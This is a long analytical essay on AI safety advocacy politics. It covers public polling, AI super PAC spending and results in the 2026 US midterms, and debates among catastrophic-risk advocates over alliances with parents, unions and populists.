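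Concern doesn't always lead to action either. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that their greatest worry about AI was that it would replace human relationships, followed by job losses. In Social Change Lab's trial, those two subjects were much less effective than the environment at making people willing to act. Seismic also reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. A drop that steep may partly reflect differences between surveys.

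Concern for children may be strongest among voters AI safety groups seldom reach. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults, describes a group that leans towards Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, relies more on traditional media and has stronger views on children's safety and national sovereignty. It suggests that policy advocates with mostly urban, online networks may not be writing for these people. British parties are an imperfect guide to American ones, but this group's views on children's safety and sovereignty resemble those of the family groups and populists who joined the American alliance.

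American politicians are more divided by party than the Gallup figures suggest, at least on data centres. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from one, for AI sceptics, to five, for AI boosters. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Scores on other AI subjects were more mixed within each party. Most Americans side with the Democrats on data centres, since seven in ten oppose building them in their own communities.

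A November 2026 exit poll came closer to measuring how much AI matters in a vote. NBC found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. That is a high share for a subject that barely featured in the previous midterms, but voters could give several issues the same weight. More of them cited other concerns, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The wording also grouped voters angry about a data centre's electricity use with those afraid of superintelligence. Hendrycks's caution is worth taking seriously because he runs the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from a bolder reading of the poll.

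### The donors and their super PACs

Much of the AI money in the 2026 campaigns came through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates.

The best-known network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and favors light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state law. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The Nation (2026) adds Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Ron Conway, the investor who apparently lobbied Newsom against SB 1047. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according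 to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Public First, its main opponent, wants stronger safeguards and also has money from a frontier developer. Anthropic gave $40 million to the associated nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Gage. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Anthropic's condition keeps its money out of campaign advertisements, but a nonprofit whose other costs are covered can ask other donors to fund its political spending.

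These donors make it awkward for Public First to attack Big Tech. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, described the contest between the networks as partly a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers, staff and investors. A populist who distrusts every AI company has little reason to trust either network.

Two smaller groups took up the populist argument more directly. Guardrails Alliance has support from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups spent mainly against candidates they considered too close to the industry.

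The groups that favour regulation outspent those that don't. Gage uses a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer to count $44.4 million from Public First, its allies and the populist groups, and $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side, a total of $72.3 million. A tracker run by the writer Molly White put the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Both totals cover federal elections. Meta also put at least $65 million into separate political committees, according to Particle News' *AI-backed PACs flood 2026 primaries with cash while avoiding AI in ads*.

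### What the advertisements said

In the primaries, the two main networks said little about AI. Their advertisements mostly covered subjects such as immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to Particle News, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting. Donors worried about catastrophic risk therefore often paid for messages that mentioned neither catastrophe nor children. This may be a sensible way to elect a sympathetic legislator, but a win doesn't show whether voters care about AI safety, and the candidate has made them no promise about it.

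The Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign, by contrast, advertised to voters about AI itself. Guardrails Alliance was also open about its purpose, telling TechCrunch that it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic".

Candidates were much more willing than the main networks to attack technology firms. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline". The populist framing had become an ordinary Democratic campaign message, but it focused on electricity bills and local construction instead of AI safety.

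Conservatives could also use populism against regulation. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in Kansas the Alliance for a Better Future, the family-policy coalition, bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Gage classes the alliance as a pro-AI ally of Leading the Future. This classification is hard to reconcile with the alliance's support for child-safety rules and state protections, or with the $810,000 it spent to help Susan Collins, who had co-sponsored the moratorium's removal. The alliance may have wanted rules for children while opposing the kind of regulation it associated with the left.

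### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, attracted more AI money than any other candidate when he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

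Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future could claim to have helped defeat a candidate who had written a frontier-AI law, but the result doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats rejected such laws. It also doesn't show that the larger budget wins, because Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost.

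A super PAC like Leading the Future may care less about one seat than about frightening other politicians. Sledge describes the model, which the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC Fairshake developed in 2024, as building a huge fund and using it to punish opponents and reward friends. Bores said in his concession speech that "the AI oligarchs" had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back". He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

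A defeated candidate has a reason to see it that way, but later events partly support him. The next month, Illinois enacted its frontier law, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. These actions don't rule out deterrence, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no public record.

Leading the Future became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

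### The November results

Democrats won the elections in a landslide, taking both chambers of Congress and flipping more than 40 Republican House seats. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes the win partly to voters' anger over data centres. The results of candidates backed by the two main AI networks allow a rough comparison between the effects of AI money and party.

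| Network | Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Democratic | Moskowitz | None |
| Leading the Future | Republican | None | Buckhout, Flint, Graham |
| Public First | Democratic | Brooks, Poindexter, Rutinel, Wiener | None |
| Public First | Republican | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Mealer, Singer |

*The table covers the candidates Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's other winners, who were in safe seats.*

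All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party predicts 12 of the 13 results. The network that backed a candidate predicts the results much less well. Public First's candidates won five races and lost four, while Leading the Future's won one and lost three.

In Florida's 25th District, the networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's choice, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's, the Republican Scott Singer. If voters were punishing candidates for siding with the AI industry, Moskowitz should have lost support. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he lost in November even though the district had been redrawn to favour his party.

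The South Carolina race is the best evidence of a backlash against AI. Andrews made data centres a theme of her campaign and won a Senate seat in a strongly Republican state. Leading the Future's network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, depending on the count, more than it spent in any other competitive general-election race. But the national swing to the Democrats may have mattered more than the nickname.

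That swing also hurt Republicans who had opposed the industry. Collins lost her seat in Maine. Ken Paxton, who as Texas attorney general had investigated Meta and Character.AI over their chatbots, lost a Senate race. Neither contest was mainly about AI, but a record that catastrophic-risk advocates or parents' groups might admire was not enough to save either candidate.

The populist groups have the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so they had ten targets in total. Nine were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave can't explain why the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost, but one race is too little evidence to credit Guardrails Alliance's spending.

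Super PACs can also produce a good record by choosing easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's wins in safe seats should likewise count for less. Its spending there may still have bought goodwill from people who were going to be in Congress anyway, which can help when a preemption bill comes up.

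Local ballot measures let voters judge part of the AI industry without choosing a party. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are much better evidence of public hostility than any congressional race. But the measures covered buildings, land and tax breaks, not the AI models that companies train in the data centres.

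The 2026 elections didn't provide a fair test of the framings, which would need similar districts where otherwise comparable campaigns talked about children, technology firms or catastrophe. The elections did change who can write federal law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, a prominent critic of SB 1047, was giving up. Public First had hoped to build support in both parties, but of the winners in the table, it helped four Democrats and only one Republican.

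## The dispute among catastrophic-risk advocates over these alliances

Catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about whether to keep looking for allies among parents, unions and populists. The dispute is over whether an alliance that can block a bad law can also produce a good one, and what the advocates would have to say or give up to keep it together. Few of them regret the help they received from these groups in 2025. Even Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who became one of the sharpest critics of building a popular movement, counted the moratorium's defeat among AI safety's few recent victories.

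### The case for a broad movement

Few people have extinction as their main fear. In February 2026, about 300 people attended the largest protest so far by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a protest, but the petition did stop the project.

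Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the fullest case for allying with people who have more everyday worries. Alexander McCoy, who led the left-wing coalition at Humans First, told the newsletter that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He expects Congress to legislate on AI with or without catastrophic-risk advocates, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the law. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is extinction, but he is willing to take "side roads" to that subject through people's worries about their children, their jobs or a data centre behind the school.

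The older strategy depended on quiet access to researchers, executives and officials. Its results included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But a policy that rests on a few sympathetic officials can disappear when they leave, as Biden's order did when Trump revoked it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported in late 2025 that the EU was also about to weaken and delay its law.

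Supporters of an alliance also think its members can agree on what to demand. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* argues that some policies would satisfy both catastrophic-risk advocates and people concerned with present harms on their own terms. Testing before release is the clearest example, because both parents and catastrophic-risk advocates need a law that lets somebody examine a model and delay its release. *We are fighting a shared battle*, another forum post, goes further by tracing all the harms to the power of AI companies, which it says only a coalition could limit.

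Agreement on testing can end when legislators decide what to test for. California's SB 1119 requires companies to look only for harm to children. Agreeing that a company is to blame helps even less, because a union that wins bargaining rights over AI, or a town that keeps out a data centre, may have no further quarrel with the company.

McCoy also borrows a rule from left-wing organising, that a movement should focus on the people most affected because they will fight hardest. A reader commenting at Transformer objected that this makes no sense for extinction, which would affect everyone. The reader is right about who would be harmed, but McCoy was talking about motivation. Someone who has already lost work to AI, or found a fake nude image of herself online, has a reason to join a protest now.

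Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement could contain many quarrelling groups because they all wanted to limit warming. AI campaigners have no equivalent goal. PauseAI responds by welcoming anyone worried about AI who accepts its proposed remedy, a pause. This keeps the demand clear but excludes people who want safer chatbots and don't object to more capable ones.

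Movements can also take longer than many catastrophic-risk advocates think they have. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, draws hope from the British campaign against slavery, but it took 20 years to end the slave trade and about three more decades to abolish slavery itself.

### Leicht's objections and his alternative

Leicht's first warning came six weeks before the moratorium vote, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), which criticised AI policy groups that had adopted Republican language after Trump's return to office. He argued that Republicans notice when a group that has spent years on left-of-centre regulation starts calling its projects "America First", and that the group loses its reputation for neutral expertise while gaining little trust. In his view, convincing Republicans would require commitments that damage the group's standing with Democrats, who would remember them when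 they regained power.

He thought Republicans could well lose the midterms, and they did, so a group allied only with them would now face a Democratic Congress. But he objects to pretence, and he accepts that some concerns fit Republican politics naturally, such as competition with China and the effect of AI on American workers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was a Tea Party organiser long before he worked on AI. Humans First is harder to judge, because Amy Kremer's support for Trump is genuine but staff at a catastrophic-risk organisation had sought someone like her.

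*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) extends the criticism to mass movements. Leicht argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and treat a change of demand as betrayal. But useful AI policy has to change often, because it depends on technical facts such as how developers divide computing power between training a model and running it. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand.

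Leicht adds that such a movement could not easily tell whether it was succeeding. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can see what works by counting deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. Members would therefore drift towards goals with visible progress, and their dislike of large companies might displace the founders' concern about extinction.

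Humans First partly fits this prediction. Within months it became a conservative group that protested against data centres and then called for visa restrictions. But it also asked Trump to require government approval of frontier models, so it kept its original concern while adding new ones. One organisation in its first year is weak evidence for or against a theory of movements.

Leicht's third objection is that a badly run protest could damage the credibility of experts, because few people know the arguments for AI safety in any detail and the protest could become the main thing they know about it. Militant activists sometimes help moderates by drawing attention to a subject. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose unpopular road blockades helped more moderate groups win changes in home insulation policy. Leicht replies that this works only when the public can tell militants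 from moderates, which is difficult if the same donors fund both.

The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Three months later, Illinois enacted its frontier law after nearly unanimous votes, so the attack did not make it impossible to pass such laws, though advocates may have lost goodwill in ways that public records don't show.

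Leicht also foresaw the charge of astroturfing. A politician who receives a few thousand calls takes them as a sign that many other voters agree. If donors turn out to have organised the callers, the politician may discount the calls, even those from people who would have called anyway. Leicht thought the moratorium failed partly because its supporters could not make this accusation convincingly in 2025.

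Leicht wants many narrow organisations, each speaking for one constituency on one issue, instead of a movement. His model is Encode, a youth group that worked on AI-generated child abuse material. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on jobs. One group's mistakes would then do less damage to the others, and the groups could still help each other in particular fights.

This narrow kind of alliance resembles the one that defeated the moratorium, which is a point in its favour. But narrowness did not protect Encode from suspicion. The Dossier used Encode's work on Utah's HB 286 to argue that child safety was a cover for something else. And a group that cares only about copyright has no obvious reason to stay in the alliance for a fight over frontier models once it has won on copyright.

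### What each ally means by "safety"

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a different weakness of broad alliances before most of these groups had met. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) draws on his long, informal conversations with people about what they meant by consciousness. He remembered about 30 of these conversations and sorted the answers into 17 kinds, from the ability to examine one's own thoughts to the sense of balance. Almost everyone considered consciousness valuable, and more than 80% seemed surprised to learn what others meant by it.

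Critch called the result a conflationary alliance. Many people can support the claim that X is important because each means something different by X, so the alliance grows with the number of meanings. A precise definition would split it into smaller groups. Members therefore tend to resist defining the word, deliberately or from habit, and the alliances that avoid definitions last longest. Readers criticised Critch's method because he relied on memory and took few notes. This makes his numbers unreliable, but the concept doesn't depend on them.

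He listed "safety" among the other words in AI debates that people might conflate, without arguing the point. It isn't hard to argue:

- Parents usually mean that a chatbot will not manipulate a child, talk to one about sex or encourage self-harm.
- Populists mean protection for ordinary people from companies that could take their jobs, censor them or escape the courts.
- Catastrophic-risk advocates mean that a model cannot help anyone kill thousands of people and will stay under human control.

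A company could satisfy many parents by barring minors from its chatbot and still train a model that breaks into other firms' computers. It could also address the fear of losing control of AI by building a model that never disobeys, then confirm the populists' complaint by using that model to replace half its staff.

Some catastrophic-risk advocates think they have already lost control of the term "AI safety". *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complains that people with smaller concerns co-opted it. A reader's reply to *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This* recalls an attempt to replace it with "AINotKillEveryoneism", a clear term but one that legislators are unlikely to use. Opponents exploit the ambiguity of "safety". The Dossier called it "the most elastic word in Washington" and warned that its meaning could shift from protecting children to suppressing inconvenient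 speech.

The alliance against the moratorium only partly fits Critch's definition, because its members gave different public reasons but all meant the same thing when they asked senators to remove the clause. The Pro-Human AI Declaration fits better, because its signers could each read "replace" differently. Agreement that depends on such differences ends when someone writes a bill. Obernolte and Trahan defined catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act and exempted laws protecting minors, which gave parents and catastrophic-risk advocates different interests in the same text.

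### Carve-outs, trades and narrow rules

When allies have different interests, an opponent can try to split them by offering one of them a concession. Cruz tried this with Blackburn in 2025, and the White House tried again in 2026 by offering federal online-safety laws. Blackburn accepted the first deal but backed out a day later, and she negotiated over the second. Neither became law, and Common Sense Media rejected the 2025 compromise. There is good evidence that politicians who champion children are open to such deals, but much weaker evidence that child-safety organisations would abandon their allies.

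Catastrophic-risk advocates could be the ones who leave the coalition. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, published in autumn 2025, Leicht urged them to accept preemption of some state laws, including laws on subjects other than frontier models, in return for strong federal rules on frontier models. He expected a broad coalition to neglect those rules. For example, a popular bill on children might also require tests for catastrophic risk. If the industry could not stop the bill, it could offer to drop its opposition in return for removal of the testing clause. Parents' groups would then have to endanger their own bill to keep a clause that catastrophic-risk advocates wanted.

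He imagined a worse scenario in which a super PAC targeted politicians who talked to AI safety groups. Child-safety groups and unions might then stop inviting AI safety groups to meetings.

In 2025, legislators removed audits from two California children's bills, but the audits were for children's safety, and the sponsors lost them too. Utah's combined bill failed. But more than 150 parents asked New York's governor to sign the RAISE Act without changes, so allies have defended a frontier law at least once, even if they could not save its toughest provisions. Encode was still working on California's chatbot bill in 2026. No public evidence suggests that children's groups have excluded their AI safety partners.

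Leicht later complained that the alliance had become too strong to leave. After Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht's essay *The Flood* (2026), the advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not discuss the draft's safety rules. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks AI safety groups had committed themselves to partners who would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models, and that other legislators learned from the campaign to avoid the subject. He admits that he liked the draft and that it probably would not have passed anyway.

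The groups that opposed the draft bet on getting a better offer later, and they got one. The July bill preempted less state law and let the government suspend dangerous models, and Trahan's November outline would leave stricter state laws in place. The Democrats' victory probably explains the November change better than the advertisements do. The delay has also had a downside, because Congress has still passed none of these proposals while the models have kept improving.

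Even if nobody buys off an ally, each ally may win only its own narrow rule. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries about the patchwork this would create. Transformer explains that separate laws could place inconsistent demands on companies and leave gaps between them. The states are already building such a patchwork, with audits of children's safety in California and of catastrophic risk in Illinois. Brundage prefers a single federal system, which would be tidier, but Congress has not created one. In practice, the states have had to choose between a patchwork and fewer rules.

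Narrow rules may also reduce the political pressure for broader ones. In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht argues that an age check lets a company present the problem as solved. Teenagers get around the check, as they appear to have done in Britain, where VPN downloads surged after the Online Safety Act took effect. The company can then blame the child or the parents. He wants legislators to ask how a persuasive chatbot should treat vulnerable people of any age.

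His essay fits poorly with his advice to build narrow organisations. A parents' group could demand rules that protect everyone, but its members joined to protect children and may settle for rules that do only that. Public pressure has, however, lasted longer than he feared. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, and over the next year or so California passed a stricter chatbot law and at least ten states sued the company.

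### Partisan allies and the White House

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth but spends much of her time campaigning about zoning, which leads people to doubt that the asteroid is real. The post argues that AI safety organisations should take no position on unrelated subjects and should find champions in both parties. It cites climate change as a cautionary example. Industries threatened by regulation spent decades portraying climate change as a left-wing cause, and according to the post, activists made this easier by taking positions on unrelated issues.

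Chatbots that harm children are related to AI policy, unlike zoning, so the advice does not rule out working with parents. It is harder to follow in an alliance with Bannon or Kremer, because people also associate the alliance with their views on other subjects. The progressives in New Jersey who distrusted Humans First were worried about immigration and women's rights, not AI.

A commenter on the post wanted catastrophic-risk advocates to join the left openly, because the left already wants to restrict AI. The commenter also thought that aversion to the left had led many safety-minded people to work for AI companies. A reply pointed out that much of the left considers AI a scam, which is nearly the opposite of believing that it could kill everyone. A movement with support only on the left would also have to get its bills past a Republican president until January 2029.

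The 2026 elections suggest that AI is becoming more partisan, but these alliances are probably not the reason. Trump revoked Biden's executive order even though it came from expert advice and not from a mass movement. Hawley, Blackburn and Bannon made opposition to the moratorium harder to dismiss as a Democratic cause.

A more serious possibility is that the advocates will lose access to the administration. Leicht wrote in September 2025 that senior officials were watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to the main donors. He named nobody, but David Sacks expressed the same suspicion when he attacked Humans First in 2026. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation complained in the think tank's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) that "safetyists" and "accelerationists" had become too hostile for productive compromise.

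That was too pessimistic, because the alliance did not permanently shut advocates out. Within weeks, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, published a post about his disagreements with the safety movement and how to reduce them. Leicht welcomed it in *A Coalition For The Future* as a sign of movement towards common ground. In 2026 Trump set up voluntary testing of advanced models, and both Obernolte and Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium, worked on bills about catastrophic risk. New evidence of what AI agents could do probably contributed more to this change than any personal relationship did. Nobody can know whether advocates would have got a better hearing if they had stayed out of the moratorium fight, but the administration's allies wanted preemption before the alliance existed.

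### Honesty about one's main reason

Someone who fears human extinction from AI can also sincerely want to protect children from chatbots. Mowshowitz saw nothing dishonest in using every sound argument against the moratorium, including secondary ones. The ethical problem arises when advocates conceal their main goal or exaggerate a harm to persuade people.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely warn of extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* makes a similar charge, that some people fighting a broader war against AI treat child safety as "a useful entry point". A campaign can honestly test several true statements and use the one that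 works best, but this could still leave people with a false idea of the campaign's purpose.

ControlAI, a British campaign that now warns politicians openly about extinction, had earlier campaigned against deepfakes. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current plan of briefing politicians directly, attacked advocates who avoid talking about extinction. In the comments on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the deepfakes campaign misleading and accused it of cherry-picking statistics. He guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, with the real aim of slowing AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He also wrote that many people would think it dishonest to work in AI policy and believe in extinction risk without making that belief abundantly clear.

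Alfour's standard is hard for an alliance to meet. A joint petition cannot list every signer's reasons in order of importance, and even the staff of one organisation may have different main concerns. Habryka thought strict regulation of deepfakes would be a bad idea if AI posed no existential risk, and his objection suggests a more workable test. Advocates can ask whether a proposal would still be worth passing if there were no danger of catastrophe. If it would, they can fairly argue for it on behalf of children, provided they don't hide their other motive from allies or legislators.

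A ban on data centres justified by false claims about their water use would fail that test. Andy Masley, a blogger who fears advanced AI, has spent much of his time correcting such claims, and readers have asked him why he doesn't go along with them for the sake of AI safety. He answers that honesty is part of what AI safety should offer the public. He also gives a practical reason, which is that people who believe chatbots are wasteful and useless will find it harder to believe that AI could become dangerously capable.

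Advocates also owe their allies honesty. For his proposed deal on preemption, Leicht suggested that groups tied to the broader coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while letting congressional offices know they would not fight the deal. If parents later discovered that a partner had done this, they would have good reason never to trust it again. The advice is hard to reconcile with his warning that people in politics notice opportunism. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for a movement for everyone, in which people work honestly on what they believe, and rejects pretending to be conservative to attract conservatives.

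### Access, time and public attention

Supporters say that allies provide access to politicians. Bannon could reach Republican senators who would not have taken a call from the Center for AI Safety, and Common Sense Media already knew the legislators who wrote chatbot laws. But ControlAI also got meetings by itself. Alfour reports that it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on extinction risk by February 2026 and that 112 supported its campaign. A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them, looked up five and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. ControlAI's record shows that politicians will listen to a direct warning about extinction, but not that they will take political risks to act on it. Allies with voters behind them are more useful for persuading politicians to take those risks.

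It is easier to show that the alliances gained time. California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws after the Senate removed the moratorium. The House version would have blocked all three for ten years, though states could probably have avoided Cruz's final version by refusing new broadband money.

Other allies' victories may barely delay AI progress. Masley cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban on data centres in a single state would delay it by five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centres elsewhere. Masley adds that a ban would mostly affect how many people can use existing models, because developers train their most capable models at only about a dozen sites.

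Public attention to AI has grown, but much of it goes to harms other than catastrophic risk. Transformer reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology industry's growth. That concern helps catastrophic-risk advocates get a hearing, but it isn't a demand to regulate the risks those advocates care about most. Similarly, Masley found that very few opponents of data centres in a poll by the news site Heatmap mentioned anything resembling the case for AI safety when they explained their views in their own words.

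He worries that if voters come to see a ban on data centres as the toughest position on AI, a politician could support one, take credit for standing up to the industry and then treat a bill on frontier models as unnecessary. So far this is speculation. Many of the Democrats who campaigned against data centres in 2026 will take their seats in January, and their votes on frontier bills will show whether he was right.
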